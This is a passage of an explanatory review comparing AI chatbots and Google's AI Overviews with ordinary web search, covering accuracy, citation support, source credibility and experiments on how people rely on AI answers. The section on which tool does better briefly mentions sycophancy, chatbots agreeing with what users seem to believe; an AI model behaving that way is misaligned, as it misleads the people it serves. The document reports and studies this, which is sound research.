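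Chatbots don't always reject false claims, either. In 2025 NewsGuard found that chatbots with web search had stopped declining to answer and were repeating more falsehoods during breaking news, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Some had drawn on unreliable outlets or mistaken Russian imitations of established newspapers for the real ones. Their accuracy seems to depend heavily on whether anyone has published a correction. Abu-Fadel cites research in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of the rest.

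### The range of claims

A right-or-wrong score doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Two accounts of the Berlin Wall can both be accurate even if one contains far more information.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the range of claims produced by 27 language models and Google search. The 155 topics included general subjects such as democracy, along with historical events and public figures from 12 countries. The researchers asked each model about each topic in 200 different ways, with and without passages from web pages. A program split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers did the same with up to 40 pages from a Google search for each topic.

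They measured diversity with a formula that ecologists use to count species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, D falls to about 2.6, because the model mostly repeats itself.

Google's pages scored 3,110 for diversity on average, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 2,621. Google's lead is at least 18.7%, because the 40 pages sampled its possible results less completely than the replies sampled the models' possible answers. Most model families had become more diverse since late 2022, so newer models may have narrowed the gap. Giving the models web passages also increased their diversity. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

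For five of the eight countries that the researchers could test this way, the models' claims about local topics matched the English Wikipedia more closely than the local-language Wikipedia. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found a similar pattern in news, with language models using less local and less diverse reporting than search engines.

A false claim raises the diversity score as much as a true one, so a higher score isn't always better. The figures also describe what many people would see collectively, since nobody reads 40 pages on a topic or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways. A single reader who opens only the first link may well see less than a chatbot would have offered.

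### Why small medical studies disagree

Medical journals have published many small comparisons of ChatGPT and Google, with contradictory results. Most tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the reasons their results differ still matter.

One reason is length. *Online Patient Education in Obstructive Sleep Apnea* (Incerti Parenti, Bartolucci and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT-3.5's answers to ten questions with the short answers that Google displayed. Two specialists gave ChatGPT a median of 5 out of 5 for quality and Google 2.5. The biggest difference was in completeness, and ChatGPT's answers typically ran to 417 words while Google's ran to 41. *Use of Generative AI for Improving Health Literacy in Reproductive Health* (Burns, Bakaj and colleagues, 2024) compared Google with the same version of ChatGPT on what to do after missing a contraceptive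 pill, and Google did better. ChatGPT's answers were again several times longer, but the specialist found them vague and confusing, with too much information. This was one doctor's written judgement, and the researchers put only the first of their 11 ChatGPT questions to Google.

Studies also differ in what they grade. Google beat the chatbots in *The Reliability Gap* (Nelson, Beauchamp and Pace, 2025), which graded websites about rosacea. The researchers searched for "Rosacea" on Google and Bing, and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to name the top 20 websites about the condition. They didn't ask the chatbots any medical questions, so a chatbot that recommended poor websites may still explain rosacea well.

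The better tool can depend on the criterion, even within a single study. Hristidis, Ruggiano and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT vs Google for Queries Related to Dementia and Other Cognitive Decline*, asked both tools 60 questions. ChatGPT's answers were more relevant, but it never named a source, while Google always did. Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages, so Google has lost much of that advantage.

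Two later studies favour the chatbot. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-4o at 5.83 on average and Google at 4.75. *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google* (Smick, Ayoola and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 21 questions about gynaecological cancers, taking Google's top unsponsored page as its answer. Four physicians gave one of the top two accuracy scores to 87% of GPT-4's answers and 67% of Google's pages.

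The gap in completeness was wider, with the physicians rating 37% of the pages incomplete, compared with 1% of GPT-4's answers. One question was how long the patient would live with stage IB endometrial cancer, and a general page about the disease may be accurate without answering that. One physician commented that everything on a page was correct but it didn't answer the question. The accuracy scores are not very reliable, because the four physicians barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.08 for Google's pages and 0.11 for GPT-4's answers.

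### Which does better, and when

A chatbot hardly needs a search engine for well-known facts that don't change. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five small or older models on such questions, and each got at least 98.5% right from memory. On questions beyond their memory, they got only 19% to 39% right without search, mainly because they often declined to answer.

With search available, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast reached 83% on these harder questions. Mistral Small gained little or nothing, because it searched for only 20% of them. Of the 152 it didn't look up, it declined to answer 90, got 42 right and got 20 wrong. For recent or obscure facts, a chatbot is a good choice only if it searches; otherwise, a results page is safer.

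Search improves accuracy less for stronger models on more typical questions. In *WildSEEK* (2026), it did not meaningfully improve the factual accuracy of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, perhaps because they had already learned most of the information the questions required. Search generally reduced other failures, most clearly sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe.

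Chatbots with web access do better when a question may rest on a false story, while a search results page is better for seeing the range of claims about a subject, if the reader opens several links. There is less evidence about everyday questions with one clear answer. Liu and colleagues tested language models without web access, and NPR tested only propaganda, so neither compared a leading chatbot with web access to a search results page on ordinary questions. Such a chatbot would probably answer more of them correctly, because it can recall common facts almost perfectly and look up many of the others.

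## Do the cited pages support the answer, and are they good sources?

AI search services link to web pages so that readers can check the answers. The links help only if the pages support the answer and are reliable. Researchers have examined both, mostly in Google's AI Overviews.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced two measures of support. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of the answer's citations that support the statements they accompany.

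Take a made-up answer to the question about dogs and grapes, with four sentences and four cited pages, A to D:

| Sentence | Cited page | What the page contains | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grapes are poisonous to dogs. | A | Grapes are poisonous to dogs | Yes |
| They can cause kidney failure. | A | Nothing about kidneys | Yes, by B |
| | B | Grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs | |
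| Early signs include vomiting and loss of appetite. | C | Vomiting only | Yes, by C and D together |
| | D | Loss of appetite only | |
| Raisins are poisonous too. | none | | No |

Three of the four sentences have full support:

citation recall = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

The answer has five citations, because page A appears twice. Four of them do their job, and the second use of page A doesn't:

citation precision = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

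Pages C and D each support only half of the sentence that cites them. Both still count because together they support the whole sentence, and no single cited page does. If the answer had also cited a page that listed both signs, C and D would not have counted.

The harmonic mean of recall and precision is 77%. Either measure alone is easy to satisfy. An answer that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision. One good citation in an answer with ten other, uncited sentences would give perfect precision but low recall.

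The sentence about raisins is true, but it lowers recall because the reader has no page to check it against. Liu, Zhang and Liang want a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They point out that they measure whether readers can check an answer, not whether it is right.

In one study, 34 people graded answers from four services in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. The share was 11% for YouChat and 69% for Perplexity. Of the citations themselves, 74.5% on average supported the sentence they were attached to.

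Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, but the graders found its answers the least helpful. When someone asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The pages supported those sentences, but the sentences didn't answer the question. So a service can raise its precision by copying even irrelevant text from its sources.

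### An audit with obscure questions

Much newer figures come from Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models. The New York Times asked it to test Google's AI Overviews, and the resulting article also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi searched Google for each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of mostly obscure facts, in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two rounds, Google moved the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

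Oumi says its program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and converted it to text. If no overview appeared, the program waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. It then collected the cited sources. Most links in an overview lead to a particular passage on a page. Oumi assessed only overviews in which every link did this and it could find every passage.

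OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each overview with the reference answer. A second model, Oumi's own HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported each claim in the overview.

| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews that lacked full support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

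(The 54% follows from the two figures above it.) Counted claim by claim, the cited passages supported 67%.

The overviews therefore became more accurate while their sources backed them less often. But an overview is correct if it gives the right answer to the question, and fully supported only if the cited passages back everything in it. An overview that names the right winner of a prize but adds a remark about her career that none of the passages mention is correct but not fully supported. Longer overviews contain more claims that could lack support, so the drop could be partly because Gemini 3 wrote more. Oumi suggests instead that models that reason before they answer may make up more.

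The links sometimes do little to help a reader catch an error. Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three links, one led to a Facebook post by his daughter that gave no opening date, one to a travel blog that was vague about the date, and one to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Another overview contradicted a good source. It linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

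Google told The New York Times that the study had "serious holes". It said that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. It preferred SimpleQA Verified, its own corrected version. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3 points of each other on the two tests, and left readers to decide whether Google's products should be judged on a test Google made.

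That reply answers the first objection fairly well. Wrong reference answers also can't affect the finding that only 67% of claims were supported, because comparing an overview with its sources doesn't require a reference answer. But the reply doesn't answer the second objection, since the questions in SimpleQA Verified are just as obscure.

Google is right that these results, like other SimpleQA scores, don't carry over to everyday searches. The Miami Herald article nevertheless applies the error rate to the more than 5 trillion searches Google handles each year, and arrives at tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That estimate also assumes that every search produces an overview, but about half of the real queries that Grossman and colleagues tested did.

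Another worry is that one AI model is grading another. Oumi had people check small samples of the verdicts. On 25 correct overviews, they estimated HallOumi++'s false positive rate at 0% and its false negative rate at about 3%. That is somewhat reassuring, but 25 overviews is a very small sample, and Oumi has an interest in showing that its checker works.

### An audit with trending questions

Xu and colleagues checked the 7,583 overviews that Google produced for their trending queries in spring 2026, a larger and quite different set. More than half were about sport or entertainment.

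They downloaded the main text of the cited pages, apart from those on social media sites, which often block automated visits. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then split each overview into atomic claims, about 13 on average. Finally, the same model compared every claim with the full text of all the pages that the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | Share of claims | Example of a claim and what the cited pages contain |
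|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*; a page confirms it |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m.; a page gives that time for the 2025 ceremony |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024; one page gives 2024 and another 2023 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon; a page explains that it loops around without entering orbit |
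| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS; no page mentions AXS |

If "clear" and "vague" both count as supported, 89.0% of the 98,020 claims are supported and 11.0% are not. The 11.0% consists of 4.1% that at least one cited page contradicts and 7.0% that no cited page addresses. The Oscars example suggests that "vague" is a generous label, but counting the vague claims as unsupported would only raise the 11.0% to about 15%.

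Two graduate students, one of them the lead author, checked by hand how well the model extracted claims and judged whether they were supported. In 100 overviews, they found that 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty and that the model had missed 273 other facts. They then checked 100 of the verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overstated the support. They found no mistakes among the 60 claims it had marked as unsupported.

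The "clear" label is the weak point. It covers more than four-fifths of all claims, but the students checked only 20 of those verdicts and found one wrong. With so small a sample, the true error rate could be several per cent, which would matter when the total share of unsupported claims is only 11%.

Other features of the method make the overviews look worse than they are. A claim that came from an Instagram post counted as unsupported because the researchers hadn't collected the post. Xu and colleagues calculated that the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3% if, in every overview that cited social media, those posts supported all the doubtful claims. Weather pages could also change before the crawler reached them, so a correct temperature might count as unsupported. This is the main reason only 48% of claims in the climate category counted as supported.

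Health did best, with 95% of claims supported, followed by politics with 94%. But the health figure comes from only 74 overviews, and trending health queries are probably not typical of what worried patients type.

### Why one audit found a third unsupported and the other a ninth

Some of the difference comes from the questions. Dozens of pages give the date of a big football match, so an overview can easily cite one. The founding date of a small museum may appear on only a few pages, and these may give different dates.

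The amount of text the checker read probably matters at least as much. Oumi used only the passages the links pointed to, and acknowledges that Google's model may have drawn on other parts of the pages. If a passage names a prize winner and the next paragraph gives her nationality, a claim about her nationality fails Oumi's test but passes the one used by Xu and colleagues. Their test is also more lenient than citation recall, because a claim passes if any page cited in the overview supports it, even if the link beside the claim leads to a different page.

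The checkers differed too. HallOumi++ has labels such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge", so the total depends on which of these count as support. Neither team ran its checker on the other's overviews, so it is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains.

The gap also largely disappears in the results for whole overviews. Xu and colleagues found that 42% of overviews had support for every claim. Oumi's figure for February 2026 was 44% of correct overviews. An average overview has 13 claims, so at least one is likely to lack support even if the chance for each claim is low. If the 11% of claims without support had been spread at random, only about 22% of overviews of that length would have had none. The unsupported claims were instead clustered, and in 2.7% of overviews they made up more than half of the claims.

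The relevant figure depends on how people use the links. Oumi's method resembles clicking a link and reading only the passage it leads to. Someone who read several pages in full would find support for most of the claims.

### News and medicine

Audits of news answers have mostly tested whether a service credits the right publisher. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) summarises two such audits by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. In 2024 the centre asked ChatGPT Search to identify the sources of 200 quotations, and it was confidently wrong about 146. A follow-up in 2025 found that AI search services named the wrong source 60% of the time, and Grok did so 94% of the time. The testers had deliberately chosen passages whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so ordinary search was clearly better at this task.

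The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a broader study in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, and serious problems with sources in 31%. All four products have since had new models, so the figures are a poor guide to how well the products handle news now.

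Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of how several language models with web access answered medical questions. Even for one of the best systems, the cited sources didn't support about 30% of individual claims, and nearly half of the answers weren't fully supported. Oumi's result for overviews was similar, although the questions and method were different.

An answer can also come without citations. In the overviews that Aral and colleagues collected in 2025, Google displayed references 92% of the time, but only 50% of the time for queries about Covid. An answer without references has a citation recall of zero, and the reader has to start a new search to check it.

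### Are the sources any good?

Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and claimed to have won a South Dakota championship that he had made up. A day later, according to the Miami Herald, Google listed him first and mentioned the made-up victory. Google replied that most examples of this kind are searches nobody would really make. Its answer matched the blog post, so it would have passed any test of whether the source supported it.

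Researchers usually test whether AI search relies on worse sources by comparing trustworthiness ratings for the websites it cites with ratings for those on the results page. This method is rough, because a website's rating doesn't determine whether a particular page is accurate, and it has led to opposite conclusions.

| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2024 to November 2025 | March and April 2026 |
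| Queries | 11,372 in English, mostly from collections of general questions | 55,393 trending searches |
| Location of searches | 243 countries and territories | United States |
| Rating | High credibility, or medium to low | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Overview sources with a rating | 18.7% | 60.4% |
| Results-page sources with a rating | 20.8% | 48.6% |
| More credible sources | Results page | AI Overviews |

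Aral and colleagues took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets and similar websites for factual reporting and political slant. They combined its medium and low grades, so a newspaper with a patchy record counts the same as a website that promotes conspiracy theories. On this measure, AI Overviews cited significantly fewer high-credibility sources than the results page did. But about four-fifths of the sources had no rating, so the finding applies only to the remaining fifth.

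Xu and colleagues used scores that combine several sets of ratings by experts and members of the public. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the links on the first page of results. The AI Overviews sources averaged higher in all 19 topics, but the difference was not statistically significant in the three topics with the fewest rated sources.

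The choice of rating doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. When Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with factuality ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, the overviews still scored higher, 0.696 to 0.590.

A more likely explanation is what each team counted as the results page. The pages that Xu and colleagues collected had about 32 links each, many more than the traditional ten. Half of those links led to sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, where anyone can post, compared with 14% of the links in the overviews. Most people never get that far down the page. When the researchers compared the overviews with only the top links, the gap shrank and then reversed:

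| Part of the results page | AI Overviews | Results page |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three links | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five links | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten links | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| All links on the first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The figures for the overviews vary slightly because each row leaves out queries for which one side had no rated links.)

Aral and colleagues collected their results through SerpApi, a commercial service. When Grossman and colleagues used the same service, they got an average of fewer than nine sources per results page. If Aral and colleagues' pages were about as short, their comparison was closer to the upper rows of the table, where the results page does as well as the overviews or better. The two studies' findings would then differ much less than their summaries suggest.

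Evidence from political searches also points to a small difference. Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up, was known for. Among sources rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, 11.4% of those in AI Overviews had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% on the results page. The Gemini model with web search did worse, at 15.0%. Both Gemini and the overviews cited government websites such as congress.gov less often than the results page did.

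Some of the disagreement may also come from the dates and the queries, since Google changed its models between the two studies and trending searches bring up a lot of social media. Overall, the sources cited in an overview are about as good as the first few links below it, and much better than the links at the bottom of the page.

Citing better sources would not necessarily make answers better supported either, because a model can misread a Reuters article as easily as a blog post. Xu and colleagues found little relation between how credible an overview's sources were and what share of its claims they supported.

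### Different sources from the results page

Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the websites cited in AI Overviews were not among Google's top ten results, and 27% were not even among the top 100. Xu and colleagues found similar figures, with 48% of the cited websites among the top ten links and 70% somewhere on the first page, which held more than ten links. The cited websites missing from the first page had slightly higher credibility scores than those on it.

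Chatbots with web access differ more from Google's results in the websites they cite. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the websites each chatbot cited with those in Google's top ten for 1,000 ranking requests, such as the ten most reliable smartphones. The average share of all the websites that appeared in both lists was 4% for GPT-4o, 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15% for Perplexity. For more than half of the requests, GPT-4o and Google had no website in common.

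Low overlap isn't a bad sign in itself, because the web often has many adequate pages on a subject and two systems can choose different ones without either choosing badly. Grossman and colleagues found that the results pages of Google and Bing, which have competed for years, resemble each other less than Google's results page resembles its own overviews.

The kind of source matters more. For 300 queries about consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues sorted the sources into companies' own websites, independent media and reviews, and social media. Google's results were 41% independent and 34% social, while Claude's sources were 65% independent and 1% social. That seems an advantage for Claude, at least for people who trust professional reviewers more than social media users. But when the query was about buying a product, 52% to 68% of the chatbots' citations led to companies' own websites.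 A manufacturer's page may fully support the claim that its headphones have the best sound, but the manufacturer isn't impartial.

Chatbots also cited newer pages than Google did. For electronics, the median page was 62 to 90 days old, depending on the chatbot, compared with 130 days for Google. For cars, it was 148 to 217 days, compared with 493 for Google, but the size of that gap is uncertain because Chen and colleagues could date only 44% of Google's pages about cars. Newer pages help someone choosing a phone more than someone learning how an engine works.

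Studies disagree about whether AI search favours big websites. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews link to the 1,000 most popular sites more often than ordinary search results do. Grossman and colleagues found the opposite, especially at the top of the list. In their study, 53% of the first results on Google came from the 1,000 most popular sites, compared with 40% of the first sources in overviews. The two teams used different popularity rankings and different queries, which may explain the contradiction.

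### Whether the same sources come back

Anyone who repeats a search to check an earlier answer may get different sources. Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 queries twice at the same time, with the same location and type of device. On average, the two results pages shared 78% of their sources, the two overviews 66%, and the two Gemini replies 46%.

The sources varied more when the researchers made small changes to a query's wording, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or "United States" with "U.S.". They compared the lists of sources on a scale where 1 means identical and the top of the list counts most. Two runs of an unchanged query scored 0.86 for the results page and 0.69 for the overviews. After the edits, the results page scored 0.74 and the overviews 0.49. The wording of the overviews also changed more when their sources changed.

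Most of the links in an overview for a trending query change over several days. Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same trending queries on two different dates and found an identical set of links in only 0.24% of cases, with an average overlap of 16%. Some of this change is reasonable, because the news had moved on. But answers can also change when the facts don't. Kirsten and colleagues asked Google whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. The overview correctly answered no. Five minutes later it answered yes, and it gave the same wrong answer the next day.

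Someone who relies on an overview for an important decision should save its text and links, because the same search may not return either again.

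## Do people reach more accurate conclusions with a chatbot or with a search engine?

A correct answer helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. They also have to ask a good question, choose among several suggestions and notice mistakes. Experiments with human participants measure the combined result, and chatbots do worse in them than in tests of the models alone.

### Ten medical scenarios

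The most detailed evidence on health comes from Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). In autumn 2024, they gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two scenarios each, from a set of ten written by three doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined they were the patient and said what kind of care they needed, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions they had considered.

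The three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who didn't know what the first three had decided, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A participant got the second question right by naming at least one condition on that list.

One group used the language model GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Each group gave 600 responses.

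When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the model users did, but named a relevant condition significantly more often. Its odds of naming one (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times the model users' odds. If about a third of the model users succeeded, then about 47% of the control group did.

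Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Their comments suggest that many searches ended there too. AI Overviews were still uncommon, so the experiment compares 2024 models with traditional search. It also took place in a country where most people know of a good health website, and search might do worse elsewhere.

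The models' knowledge got lost at two points in the conversation:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred largely because people left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person gave only part of the necessary information in the opening message, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

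The models' advice also depended heavily on small differences in wording. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Two people given a scenario about bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room. The other added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised that person to go to the emergency room.

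The second loss occurred when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to people's scores. The models' scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people did. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions on a topic right, but fewer than 20% of its users handled the matching scenario correctly.

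The participants worked from a written description of an illness they didn't have, and they had nothing at stake. A real patient can answer a chatbot's questions about where it hurts, which might make real conversations more informative, though pain and worry could make them less so.

Smaller health experiments mostly show that chatbots help the general public little. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people judged how urgently a patient needed care before and after using a tool. With ChatGPT, their accuracy barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%. With Ada, an app built to assess symptoms, it rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada's users got better at recognising cases that people could treat at home, while ChatGPT's users got worse. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models* gave people either Microsoft Copilot or Google to answer eight questions about the Australian health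 system, such as whom to ask for an aged care assessment. The Copilot group did better on two questions, with no clear difference on the other six.

People with medical training seem to benefit more from using a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the control group. Students presumably know which symptoms to report and can recognise a good suggestion, both of which the public found hard.

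### When the tool is wrong

In the medical experiment many people ignored good suggestions. Two experiments from 2023 found the opposite problem, with people accepting bad ones.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 Americans to choose delivery vehicles. In each of five tasks, participants compared two SUVs and picked the one with more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine that returned links from Bing. The other used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without searching the web.

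In the first four tasks, people using the model chose correctly 95% of the time and those using the search engine 92%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People using the model took about half as long, 1.6 minutes per task compared with 3.4.

The researchers chose the fifth task to lead the model into an error. GPT-3.5 tended to give the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task specified seats down. This made the car with the most cargo space appear to have the least. 47% of the model's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine's users.

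Of the 51 people who used the model, 24 (47%) chose correctly. All 24 had happened to phrase their queries in a way that produced the right figure, rather than catching a wrong one. The other 27 got the wrong figure, and none of them asked about it again, though it was implausibly small for such a large car. Afterwards, the model and search engine groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

Warnings about doubtful figures helped people choose correctly. In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, the tool marked figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. On the task with the error, 53% of people who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green marks chose correctly, compared with 26% of those who saw no marks. But Spatharioti and colleagues had set up the tasks so that the doubtful figures were usually the wrong ones. Warnings would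 be less reliable in practice, since models often give wrong answers with high confidence.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people check claims. Each of the 80 participants judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program, a short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those paragraphs, or both. A final group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

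ChatGPT gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. People's accuracy depended heavily on whether it had done so:

| What participants saw | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Over all the claims, people who read the explanation were right 74% of the time and people who read the paragraphs were right 73% of the time, so the averages don't show the difference. People were also faster with the explanation, taking 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they would have done better without it. Many said that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

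Putting the sources next to the explanation didn't clearly help. People who had both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the paragraphs, yet they still misjudged more than half of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. Showing people arguments for both sides made bad explanations less misleading but also made people doubt good ones, partly because ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. For example, it supported the claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for games won by writing that Wikipedia put him third, when he actually ranks fifth.

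### How a more accurate tool can leave people worse off

Suppose 100 people look up one question each. The chatbot's answer is right for 90 of them, and the first answer on the results page is right for 80. People seldom doubt the chatbot, so they catch only one of its 10 errors. On the results page they notice that the links disagree, read further, and catch 12 of the 20 errors.

| | Chatbot | Results page |
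|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 90 | 80 |
| First answer wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Errors that people catch and correct | 1 | 12 |
| People who end up right | 91 | 92 |

The results page gives twice as many wrong first answers, but slightly more of its users end up right. People can also reject a right answer, which the table ignores. If a tool is right with probability *a*, and people keep a share *k* of its right answers and correct a share *c* of its wrong ones, the share who end up right is

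a × k + (1 − a) × c

For readers of ChatGPT's explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues, *k* was 0.87 and *c* was 0.35. This means ChatGPT had to be right about 73% of the time for its readers to match the people who read the paragraphs. It was right 78% of the time, slightly above that threshold. Without the Wikipedia paragraphs, ChatGPT was right on only 59.5% of the claims, and its readers would have been right on about 66%. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would be right on about 84%.

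These projections assume that people would treat a better model the same way. They might check it even less, but that would do little harm on average because so few errors would remain. One of those errors could still seriously harm someone if it concerned a medicine or a contract.

### Whether people check when they can

Both 2023 experiments restricted what people could look at, whereas real users can open another tab. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot designed to get half of them wrong. One question was which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. The answer is a tigress from Champawat, but the faulty version of the chatbot chose the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

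Many people still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked depended less on the answer than on their attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots. Some always checked and others never did. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style. People who consulted a second AI tool tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. This is only a correlation, because people chose where to look.

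*The Decision to Verify* also summarises research since 2023, which mostly confirms the earlier results for ordinary tasks. People performed equally well with Bing Chat and Bing's search engine across 24 tasks. In another experiment, ChatGPT users visited fewer websites than Google users and did no worse. For medical questions, however, a 2024 study found that people with an AI tool did worse than people without one, even though they could also search the web.

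*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) found much the same reliance on wrong answers. Participants answered questions about videos that they could watch or skip. An AI assistant made them considerably more accurate as long as it was right. In the last round, the researchers secretly replaced one group's assistant with a version that gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to around 20% on questions where people hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, which was the case for 45% of the answers about short videos and 60% about long ones.

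Searching can also mislead people. In five experiments by Aslett and others (2024), cited by Yazan and colleagues, people who searched online to evaluate a false or misleading news article were 18% to 22% more likely to rate it as true. In the worked example, people caught 12 errors on the results page, but they would catch fewer if the errors were rumours that many websites repeat.

### Checking rumours, then and ten days later

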